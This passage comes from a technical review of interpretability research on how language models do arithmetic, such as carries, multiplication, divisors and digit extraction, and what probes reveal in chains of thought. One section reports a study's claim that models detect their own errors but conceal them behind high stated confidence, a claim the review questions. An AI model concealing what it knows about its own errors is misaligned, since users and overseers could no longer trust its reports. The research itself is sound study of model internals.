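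Ordinary fine-tuning had also sharpened the circles with base-10 periods and barely changed the others. But the sharper circles alone seem to explain little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the original and fine-tuned models differed most, they recovered most of the improvement.

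The extra training must therefore have changed something besides the circles it targeted. Part of the reason may be that the additional weights act earlier in the network. The MLP in layer 18 uses the month and the offset to compute their sum, so correcting their positions after that MLP would come too late.

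## Carries, multiplication, common divisors and digit extraction

A rotation with period 10 gives the last digit of 6 + 8 but loses the carried 1. Rotations alone aren't enough when numbers span several tokens or the operation isn't addition. Most research on such tasks uses small transformers trained from scratch, where the correct intermediate results are still known.

### Carrying from left to right

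People add from the right because carries move to the left. But some transformers write the highest digit first. Before such a model writes the first digit of 555 + 446 = 1001, it has to compute whether a carry from the units reaches the thousands.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit addition, using one token per digit. They divide the work on each pair of digits into three subtasks:

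- **Base Add** finds the sum of the pair modulo 10.
- **Make Carry 1** checks whether the sum is at least 10.
- **Make Sum 9** checks whether the sum is exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right passes through to the left.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head does Base Add on that digit's own pair. Another checks whether the next pair to the right produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. A third checks for a carry one place further right. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest, but didn't test, that the MLP stores the correct digit for each. They tested the heads by replacing each one's output in turn with its average. On questions without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the Base Add head, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

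The model therefore uses digits at most two places to the right of the one it is computing. It can add 45 + 55, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry has to travel further. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so the carry that decides the thousands digit comes from the units, one place too far away. By this description the model should answer 0001. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives its answer as 0901, which a model would produce if it ignored sums of 9 altogether. The one-layer model may therefore handle even short chains less well than the first paper suggests.

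The follow-up used two or three layers and made rare cases, such as long carry chains, much more common in the training data. Of 46 models, 29 got fewer than 10 questions wrong out of a million. Quirke and colleagues propose that these models give each pair of digits one of three states: 0 if the sum is at most 8, 1 if it is at least 10, and U (uncertain) if it is 9. The models then combine the states from left to right with the rule

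$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For 555 + 446 the states are U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, and combining that with the third gives 1, so the answer starts with 1. The units pair has no pair to its right that could send it a carry, so its state is always 0 or 1 and the uncertainty resolves.

In four of the models, Quirke and colleagues patched activations to change only the carry that decides a digit. The digit changed, but it stayed the same when the patched-in carry matched the original. They also kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model and fixed the rest at their averages. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. With a harsher form of ablation, the model retained 62% using the chosen 48. They haven't shown that any particular head selects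 the pair that decides the carry.

The same test exposed a weakness in the method used to find the components. In a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, the selected components retained only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and 37% on those with negative answers. The missing parts were mostly attention heads that deliver the borrow. The model can do without any one of these heads, so removing them one at a time had almost no effect. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%.

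*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that two-layer models split addition into similar steps. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each position, attention in the second layer determines which positions need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of this in three language models with 7 billion parameters. A separate carrying step would explain why Baeumel and colleagues could swap the units circuit in Llama 3 8B without changing the carry.

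### Multiplication and the middle digits

Each digit of a sum depends on one pair of digits and a carry. A digit of a product depends on many pairs. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the right, then digit $k$ of the product is

$$c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad \hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \Big\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \Big\rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry. Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. For $k = 3$, the four products are 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. The carry from the previous digit is 1, so the running value $\hat c_3$ is 49, and the model should write 9 and carry 4. That carry of 1 itself depends on six other products.

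Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers, written with the units first. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, but less than 1% of the complete answers. A 12-layer model did no better. The small model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest.

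The same small architecture reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first include the written working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. Training then removes a few more tokens of the working each epoch, until only the question and the answer remain.

The successful model collects pairs of digits in the first layer and retrieves them in the second. At each position, a first-layer head attends mainly to one digit from each number, and the residual stream at that position stores the result. When the model outputs the hundreds digit, its second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the required pairs. One position holds $a_2$ and $b_0$, and another holds two pairs, $a_1, b_1$ and $a_0, b_2$.

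Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products. But they show that the output of such a head is close to $\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$, a weighted average of one vector for each digit. This average identifies both digits without multiplying them, so the multiplication presumably happens later, in the MLPs. Their analysis doesn't explain that step.

The researchers found two differences between the successful model and the one that failed. Changing one digit of the question changed the successful model's logits for the answer digits that depend on it, while the failed model missed some of these dependencies for the middle digits. A linear probe also recovered the running value $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the successful model. But they didn't swap these internal values between runs, so the evidence that the model uses the stored pairs comes mainly from its attention patterns.

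The successful model also has a periodic code for digits. In a plot of its final states, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a parallel one. A constant plus waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 explains 99% of the variance in these states and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because these six terms would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers.

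To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training and added a second objective. They attached a linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and penalised the squared difference between its output and the correct $\hat c_k$. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written working. This supports the view that the model had lacked the running value, although training on the correct intermediate result would probably help whatever the obstacle was.

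The paper's title claims too much, because the paper itself cites a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, cites another study that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% through changes such as reversing the output and starting with short numbers.

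Wei disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. He arranged the products $a_i b_j$ of two binary numbers in a grid, where long multiplication combines only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of up to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits long. Small transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

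However, the grid already pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, which the transformer of Bai and colleagues needed attention to do. The input also includes a channel that marks each cell as even or odd, so the network doesn't have to learn that either. The experiment shows that the difficulty depends on the layout and on how many steps the network may take, but not that a transformer reading digits in a line can avoid the long-range dependencies.

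### A list of divisors

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to a million. He inferred a rule from the models' answers, without examining their weights, and it predicts nearly all of those answers. The rule is that the model has learned a list of divisors and answers with the largest one that divides both inputs.

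The list depends on the base. In base 10 it contains the products of one number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and one from {1, 5, 25}. One can test divisibility by any of these from a number's final digits. The last digit is enough for 5, the last two for 4, and the last four for 16, whereas divisibility by 3, which isn't on the list, depends on every digit.

The greatest common divisor of 30,045 and 30,060 is 15. The model's list contains 5 but neither 3 nor 15, so by the rule it outputs 5. In Charton's tests, it output 5 for essentially every pair whose greatest common divisor was 15. In base 2, where the list contains only powers of 2, the output for such pairs was 1.

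The base-10 model still got 84.7% of random pairs right, because large common divisors are rare. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, so always answering 1 would be about 61% accurate, which is roughly how models did in base 31. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, accuracy reached 96.8%, though the model recognised only 38 of the divisors from 1 to 100.

With longer training in large bases, models also learned small primes that don't divide the base. In base 1000, after about 100 epochs without visible progress, accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. Charton compares the method to a sieve, since each newly learned prime splits every existing class of pairs into multiples and non-multiples. It is unrelated to the standard method, Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder.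 Training on more small numbers and more large divisors raised the best result to 91 of the first 100 divisors.

The simple rule fails when every divisor is equally common in training. The base-10 model still gave the same answer for all pairs with divisor 1, 3, 7 or 9, but the training data no longer favored 1 as that answer. The model answered 1 at epoch 266, mostly 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. So the model groups pairs by what it can detect about divisibility, and it chooses the smallest member of each group because of the training data.

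### Modular polynomials

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* examines one-layer transformers trained on operations other than addition, modulo 97. Subtraction, like addition, gives embeddings with a few strong frequencies, but the output weights differ. Multiplication uses all frequencies about equally, with the weight concentrated on cosines.

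The flat spectrum could still come from rotations. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, $2 = 3^2$ and $4 = 3^4$, so $2 \times 4 = 3^6 = 1$. A wave over the exponents has equal strength at every nonzero frequency when the numbers are listed in their usual order. The matrix algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues would predict such waves, but the paper doesn't test for them.

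The paper matches several polynomials to combinations of these patterns.

| Operation | Fourier pattern |
| --- | --- |
| $a^2+b^2$ | Embeddings like multiplication, output weights like addition |
| $a^2-b$ | Embeddings with features of subtraction and multiplication, output weights like addition |
| $ab+a+b$ | Like multiplication, since it equals $(a+1)(b+1)-1$ |
| $(a+b)^2$, $(a+b)^3$ | A few strong frequencies in the embeddings, like addition |
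| $a^2+ab+b^2$ | No clear pattern |

These are resemblances between spectra, and the paper acknowledges that it mostly doesn't derive exact algorithms. A simpler explanation for the missing pattern in $a^2+ab+b^2$ is that the network may not have had an algorithm to find, since it never generalised on this operation when trained on 30% of the pairs. It needed 80% of the pairs to generalise on this operation and 90% for $a^3+ab$, and it never learned $a^3+ab^2+b$.

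Modulo 97, $a^2+ab+b^2$ factorises as $(a-35b)(a-61b)$, although the paper attributes its difficulty to its having no factorisation. A better explanation may be that a network would need to compute two different sums and then multiply them, whereas $(a+b)^2$ depends only on $a+b$, so the network can add by rotation and then look up the square.

### Digits that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

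The probes on multiplication leave open whether the model uses the value they recover. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, addressed this question directly with a task that has an explicit formula. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$ (counted from 0 at the right), the model has to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y = \Big\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \Big\rfloor \bmod B$$

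Three 10-layer transformers, trained on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that weren't in the training data.

If the model follows the formula, it first computes $B^D$, then divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for each of these quantities. The first three were easiest to read at the token that gives $D$, and the answer at the output. The table shows the values for $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, where the answer is 15, along with the share of variance the best probe explained over all test examples. The last column gives the share that a linear model can explain from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone.

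| Quantity | Value | Probe | From $N$, $B$, $D$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $B^D$ | 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | 15.9375 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | 15 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 15 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model follows the formula step by step, because probes could already read some of the quantities before training, in a few cases nearly as well as afterwards. An untrained transformer mixes information from all earlier tokens and passes it through non-linear functions, which can be enough for a linear probe to approximate a quotient. Training greatly improved the probes for $B^D$ and the answer, but for the quotients it closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect probe.

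Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the $D$ token. An attention head reads from a token through two vectors, a key that helps set how much weight the token gets and a value that supplies the content. The researchers ran the model on one prompt and, in every layer, replaced only the keys and values that the output positions received from the $D$ token, using those from a second prompt.

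In this example, the original prompt is the one above, and the second differs in $N$, $B$ or $D$. If the $D$ token supplied the quotient, changing $N$ or $B$ in the second prompt should affect the answer. The percentages are averages over all test prompts of each kind.

| Second prompt | Its quotient, rounded down | Its answer | Original answer kept | Second prompt's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
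| $N = 100$, $B = 16$, $D = 1$ | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| $N = 255$, $B = 10$, $D = 1$ | 25 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| $N = 255$, $B = 16$, $D = 2$ | 0 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

With a quotient of 6 from the first of these prompts, the model should have answered 6. With 25 from the second, it should have answered 9, the remainder of 25 modulo 16. It answered 15 both times, or would have if these prompts behaved like the ones tested. Only a change in $D$ had any effect. ($D = 0$ would be useless as a second prompt here, because 255 is FF in base 16 and both digits are 15.)

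The output positions also get most of this information in the early layers. When Darade and Thorat blocked these positions from attending to the $D$ token in the first two layers, accuracy fell to 73%, and blocking this attention in all ten layers reduced it to 32%. Blocking it only in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%. The quotients remain readable at the $D$ token in those later layers, but the model's accuracy barely depends on attention to it there.

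Patching can miss a quantity that also reaches the output by another route, much as removing single heads missed the borrow in subtraction. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. They kept about 20% of the connections, counting each layer separately, and the models still got 93.4% of the answers right. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate routes, and nothing combines all three beforehand. All three models shared 17 of the 18 routes found in any of them.

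How the output positions then combine $N$, $B$ and $D$ is still unknown. The model may well compute a quotient there, but it would not be the one the probes found at the $D$ token.

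## What probes find in models that reason at length

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers have used probes on these chains to try to identify what kind of problem the model is solving, whether its answer is correct, and how far it has got. In arithmetic, a probe's labels can usually be calculated with a formula, as with the last digit of a sum. The labels for reasoning chains come instead from the source of the question, a grader, or a token's position in the text. A probe can therefore score well by detecting something else that correlates with the label.

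### Concepts and kinds of reasoning

A probe that separates number theory problems from geometry problems may only be detecting words such as "prime" and "triangle". To show that a model represents primality, researchers would need a probe that separates primes such as 97 from composites such as 91 (7 × 13) in problems that never use the word "prime". They would also need to show that changing the activations the probe reads changes the model's conclusions.

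Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested a much broader label, the type of reasoning a question calls for. They gave Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation) respectively. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to remove the part of the activations predictable from the dataset, the number of answer options and response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the task's format.

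This conclusion doesn't follow. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so the labels for type and dataset are identical. Removing information about the dataset makes the average activations for the three types identical or nearly identical, and as Fu and colleagues proved for numbers, a probe fitted by logistic regression fails when the class averages are the same. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy isn't evidence of such a representation. Separating the two explanations would require questions of different types in the same format.

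Their steering experiment is more informative. Pushing activations from the average for one type towards the average for another did not clearly work better than pushing them in random directions, since five of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but someone still has to work out what their features mean. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained them on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model fine-tuned on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They suppressed the three features with the highest total activation while the model reasoned. The model's mathematical formatting got worse, and suppressing one of the three made its output longer and more repetitive. These features matter for writing a solution, but selecting by total activation favours features that are useful in nearly every problem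 and would rarely pick out a feature for a particular theorem.

Features that seem to represent reasoning can also respond to individual words. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. When the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with these features into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active.

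### Whether an answer is correct

In a chain of thought, a model often reaches an answer, then rechecks it or tries again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used this to collect many answers per problem from six open reasoning models. They cut each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract and grade the answer in each piece. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was correct. The probe was allowed one hidden layer, but in many cases a linear probe did as well.

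The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
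| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles works better on mathematics than on logic puzzles, so it must have learned something fairly general. But its AIME score comes from only 30 problems. The probes' predicted probabilities also transferred badly to AIME, where they were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average.

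Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at the end. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would be about 77% accurate.

The probe is still useful for deciding when to stop the model. Zhang and colleagues stopped it once the probe's confidence in an answer reached 90%, which cut the number of tokens by 19% while accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%. A threshold of 85% cut tokens by 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are right but doesn't make full use of this information.

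They suggest that training on long chains strengthens the signal, because a probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. But the ordinary model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with over 6,000 for the reasoning model. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a strong signal in an ordinary model, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B on 200 unseen problems. The AUROC was 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model they tested.

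A probe can get such scores by recognising hard problems, on which models are more often wrong. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B the incorrect solutions had clearly higher error scores on average (0.48 against 0.28). In the reasoning model the correct solutions had slightly higher error scores, but the difference was not significant. Only 14 problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, so this is weak evidence, but the 0.85 may mostly reflect difficulty.

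### Splitting by token and by problem

The tokens in a chain all share a subject and usually a label, which makes it easy to inflate a probe's score by accident.

Suppose a researcher has 100 problems with a 1,000-token solution to each, and tosses a coin for each problem to label all its tokens "correct" or "incorrect". No probe can predict these labels for a new problem better than chance. But if the researcher trains the probe on a random 80% of all tokens, each solution contributes about 800 tokens to training and 200 to testing. The probe can learn that activations about a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 go with "incorrect", and apply that label to test tokens about the same triangle. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions can easily hold enough information to distinguish 100 problems, so the score could approach 100%. If the researcher instead trains on 80 whole problems and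 tests on the other 20, the score will be around 50%.

Splitting by solution can leak in the same way when each problem has several solutions. Subhnil and colleagues trained a correctness probe with both kinds of split, using four solutions to nearly every problem. When they split by solution, 97.6% of the test solutions had another solution to the same problem in the training set. This barely raised the AUROC, from 0.814 to 0.817 for the smaller of their two models and from 0.809 to 0.817 for the larger. With 35,854 problems, the probe may have gained little from memorising individual ones.

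### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe that detects a wrong answer would be more useful if it could also identify the faulty step. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a probe could do so in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, running both models in reasoning mode on hard competition and university-level problems.

They define the faulty step by its consequences, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it. From selected points in a wrong solution, they had the model continue several times and recorded the share $V_t$ of continuations from step $t$ that reached the correct answer. The best chance still to come is

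$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

and the decisive step is the first at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose that 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the start of a solution, and then 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 after steps 1 to 5. The decisive step is step 4. Step 2 doesn't count, because the model could still succeed after step 3.

This definition divides wrong solutions into three groups: those that were beyond rescue from the start, those that became so partway through, and near misses, which could have been rescued at every point tested.

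The researchers trained one probe to locate the decisive step using the activations from the entire solution. They compared it with a rule that doesn't use the activations and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. On 2,289 unseen solutions by the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the decisive one 46.3% of the time, and the rule did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did no better than the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that estimates $V_t$, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

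The activations may still contain the information. The average of five of the pointing probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups. The labels are also noisy because each point's label depends on only 4 to 16 continuations, which Subhnil and colleagues think is the main limitation. They also read the activations at slightly wrong positions for many steps.

Their correctness probe has a related weakness. At a 50% cut-off, it wrongly classed as correct 81% of the 8B model's solutions that were lost partway, but only 47% of its near misses. A second probe, which read the same activations but was trained differently, ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so how likely a probe is to flag each kind of failure depends on how it was trained. The leak between training and test sets also had a larger effect here. After controls, the miss rates for the 4B model's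 two groups differed by 8.5 percentage points when the researchers split the data by solution, and by 3.7 when they split it by problem.

### Does the model use the error signal?

Yuan and colleagues argue that models detect their own errors but conceal them. Models rated their confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations after the first step predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step reached 0.59.

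The text classifier is a weak comparison because it only counts words. Subhnil and colleagues gave their classifier eleven features of the whole solution, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. The classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, while their probe reached 0.81 for both. The activations improved the score by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as meaningful, so most of what this probe detects is also visible in the text.

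To find out whether the signal could improve answers, Yuan and colleagues tried four interventions on two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- Steering away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model. Choosing at random gave 56% and 72%, and taking the most common answer gave 75% for both.
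- Asking the model to revise its solution whenever it was actually wrong gained one percentage point.
- Replacing activations with those from a correct solution to the same problem cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the two half and half cut it to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal errors but can't be used to correct them. The evidence is too weak to establish this. Choosing among 12 solutions tests the probe without intervening on the model. The result suggests that a probe can separate solutions to different problems very well but hardly rank solutions to the same problem. In the replacement experiment, activations from one solution may not fit the text of another. One version of that experiment, which subtracted the error direction, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages in that column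 look like fifteenths, so this may be a difference of only two answers.

There is also no reason to expect removing a signal for "this is wrong" to produce the right answer. A better test would be to change the signal and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to go back and check its work. Yuan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning doesn't make the signal causal, but they report none of these interventions on the reasoning model.

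### Features for whole steps

An ordinary sparse autoencoder analyses one token at a time, while a step of reasoning may cover a whole sentence. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that analyses entire steps. An encoder takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses them into a list of numbers that are mostly zero. A decoder receives this list along with the same problem and earlier steps, and uses them to reconstruct the current step. Because the decoder already has the context, the list only needs to contain what is new in the step.

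Yang and colleagues started the encoder and decoder from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They then trained classifiers on the sparse features. The baseline ignores these features. The token-level column shows results for the better of two ways to use an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

| Property of the step | Baseline | Token-level | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
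| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (GSM8K) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correct (MATH-500) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Logical (MATH-500) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in predicted length (GSM8K) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The step-level features also make the first token of the step easy to predict. Yang and colleagues take these results as evidence that models represent such properties at least partly before they write a step. But the encoder receives the finished step as input, and the decoder needs the step's first token and length to reconstruct it, so the features would be expected to contain both. The results on correctness and logic are more interesting, since reconstruction doesn't directly require either. However, the token-level features predict correctness slightly better on MATH-500.

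### How far along the solution is

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. They used three small reasoning models and one chain for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions. The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and its average error was about one part. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, another of the models, the probe's predictions were most certain near the beginning and end of a chain.

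The label measures position in the text, not progress on the problem. If a model finds the answer halfway through the chain and spends the rest checking it, the label is only 50% when the problem is solved. The label also depends on chance. After 2,000 tokens, a model is halfway through if it happens to write 2,000 more, and a quarter of the way through if it writes 6,000 more.

A probe could do fairly well just by tracking the number of tokens so far, since token 200 is nearly always early. Such a probe should fail on unusually long chains, and accuracy fell to 21.2% on chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which the probes had not been trained on. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probes may partly reflect position and expected length. They also fine-tuned models to report their progress as they write. On mathematics, the best of these models was off by 16 percentage points on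 average, a smaller error than that of estimates based on position and typical length.

The probability of success from a given step would be a more meaningful measure of progress. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict this probability at each step, but the probe's average error was larger than if it had always predicted zero.

### Moving a chain's activations into a direct answer

Activation patching can show that the activations in a chain of thought affect an answer, which decoding can't. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each GSM8K problem, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied activations from the chain into the answer-only run. For almost every problem, at least one patch produced the correct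 answer, even when the chain had ended in a wrong one. When they replaced the activations in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked, so most of the successes depended on what the activations contained.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended this to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about causes. They patched activations from the chain, one at a time, into the last position of the direct prompt. On average, 17% of the patches produced the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. A linear probe could predict which patches would succeed on questions it hadn't seen, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Probes also transferred between tasks, though less well (0.65 in Llama for tasks of different types).

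For each question, they then averaged the activations that had worked ($c^+$) and those that had failed ($c^-$), and calculated the direction

$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
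| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct, rotated to the average of the failed activations | 9% | 16% |
| Direct, rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

After rotation to a question's own direction, both models wrote an average of 19 tokens, about a tenth as many as in their chains of thought. On one arithmetic problem, Llama answered −40 without a chain of thought and 80 with one. After the rotation, it wrote four short lines and gave the correct answer, 48.

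This is strong evidence that a single activation can determine whether the model succeeds, but much weaker evidence that the model had already solved the problem, because the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which patches had worked. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the patches that work are simply those that push the model towards "true", and their average pushes it the same way, whether or not the chain contained any valid reasoning. The very low accuracy after rotation to the failed activations fits this explanation, since those would push the model towards wrong answers.

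Selection can't as easily explain the arithmetic results, because the model has to produce a particular number and Llama answers only 0.4% of the multi-step problems correctly without a chain of thought. The rotation may instead work by getting the model to write out steps despite its instructions, and Llama did write 55 tokens per problem. A general tendency to write steps can't be the whole explanation, because then the average direction for the task should have helped too, and it didn't.

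Nobody can yet find these directions without the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict them from the direct prompt alone, but using its predictions did not change accuracy. They note that models trained to reason at length, unlike the two they studied, may encode useful and useless activations differently.

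## Circuits for short logical inferences

In a short logic problem, researchers know exactly what follows from the premises and how the answer should change if a premise changes, whereas probes on long chains of thought have only rough labels. *A Implies B* (2024) uses such problems to trace how three open language models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, choose a rule and apply it.

### Two rules and three facts

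A typical problem has two rules, three facts and a question:

- **Two rules:** "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- **Three facts:** "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true".
- **One question:** whether C is true.

After a few solved examples, the models answer with a short proof: "A is true. A or B implies C; C is true." The researchers analyzed only the proof's first token, here "A", because the model has to choose both a rule and a fact before writing that token. B belongs to the right rule but is false, and D is true but belongs to the wrong rule. Gemma-2-9B solved about 83% of these "or" problems and Mistral-7B about 70%. Gemma-2-27B solved 86% of a set that also included "and" problems.

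In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found 13 important attention heads and sorted them into four groups. The last column describes one head from each group.

| Group | What it must supply | Where the head's attention goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-locating (4 heads) | The rule about C is "A or B implies C" | Over 85% to the C at the end of that rule |
| Rule-moving (3 heads) | That information, at the position where the answer begins | About 50% to the C in the question |
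| Fact-processing (4 heads) | The fact that matters is "A is true" | About 60% to that sentence |
| Decision (2 heads) | The first token is "A" | About 80% to the token "A" |

The groups appear in roughly this order in the network. The rule-locating heads are in layers 19 to 23, the rule-moving heads in layers 20 to 24, the fact-processing heads in layers 24 to 26, and the decision heads in layers 28 and 30.

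### What the patching shows

The researchers first changed only the question, from C to E, so that the proof should start with "D" instead of "A". They then patched activations from the changed prompt into the original and measured how far the model's output shifted from "A" to "D".

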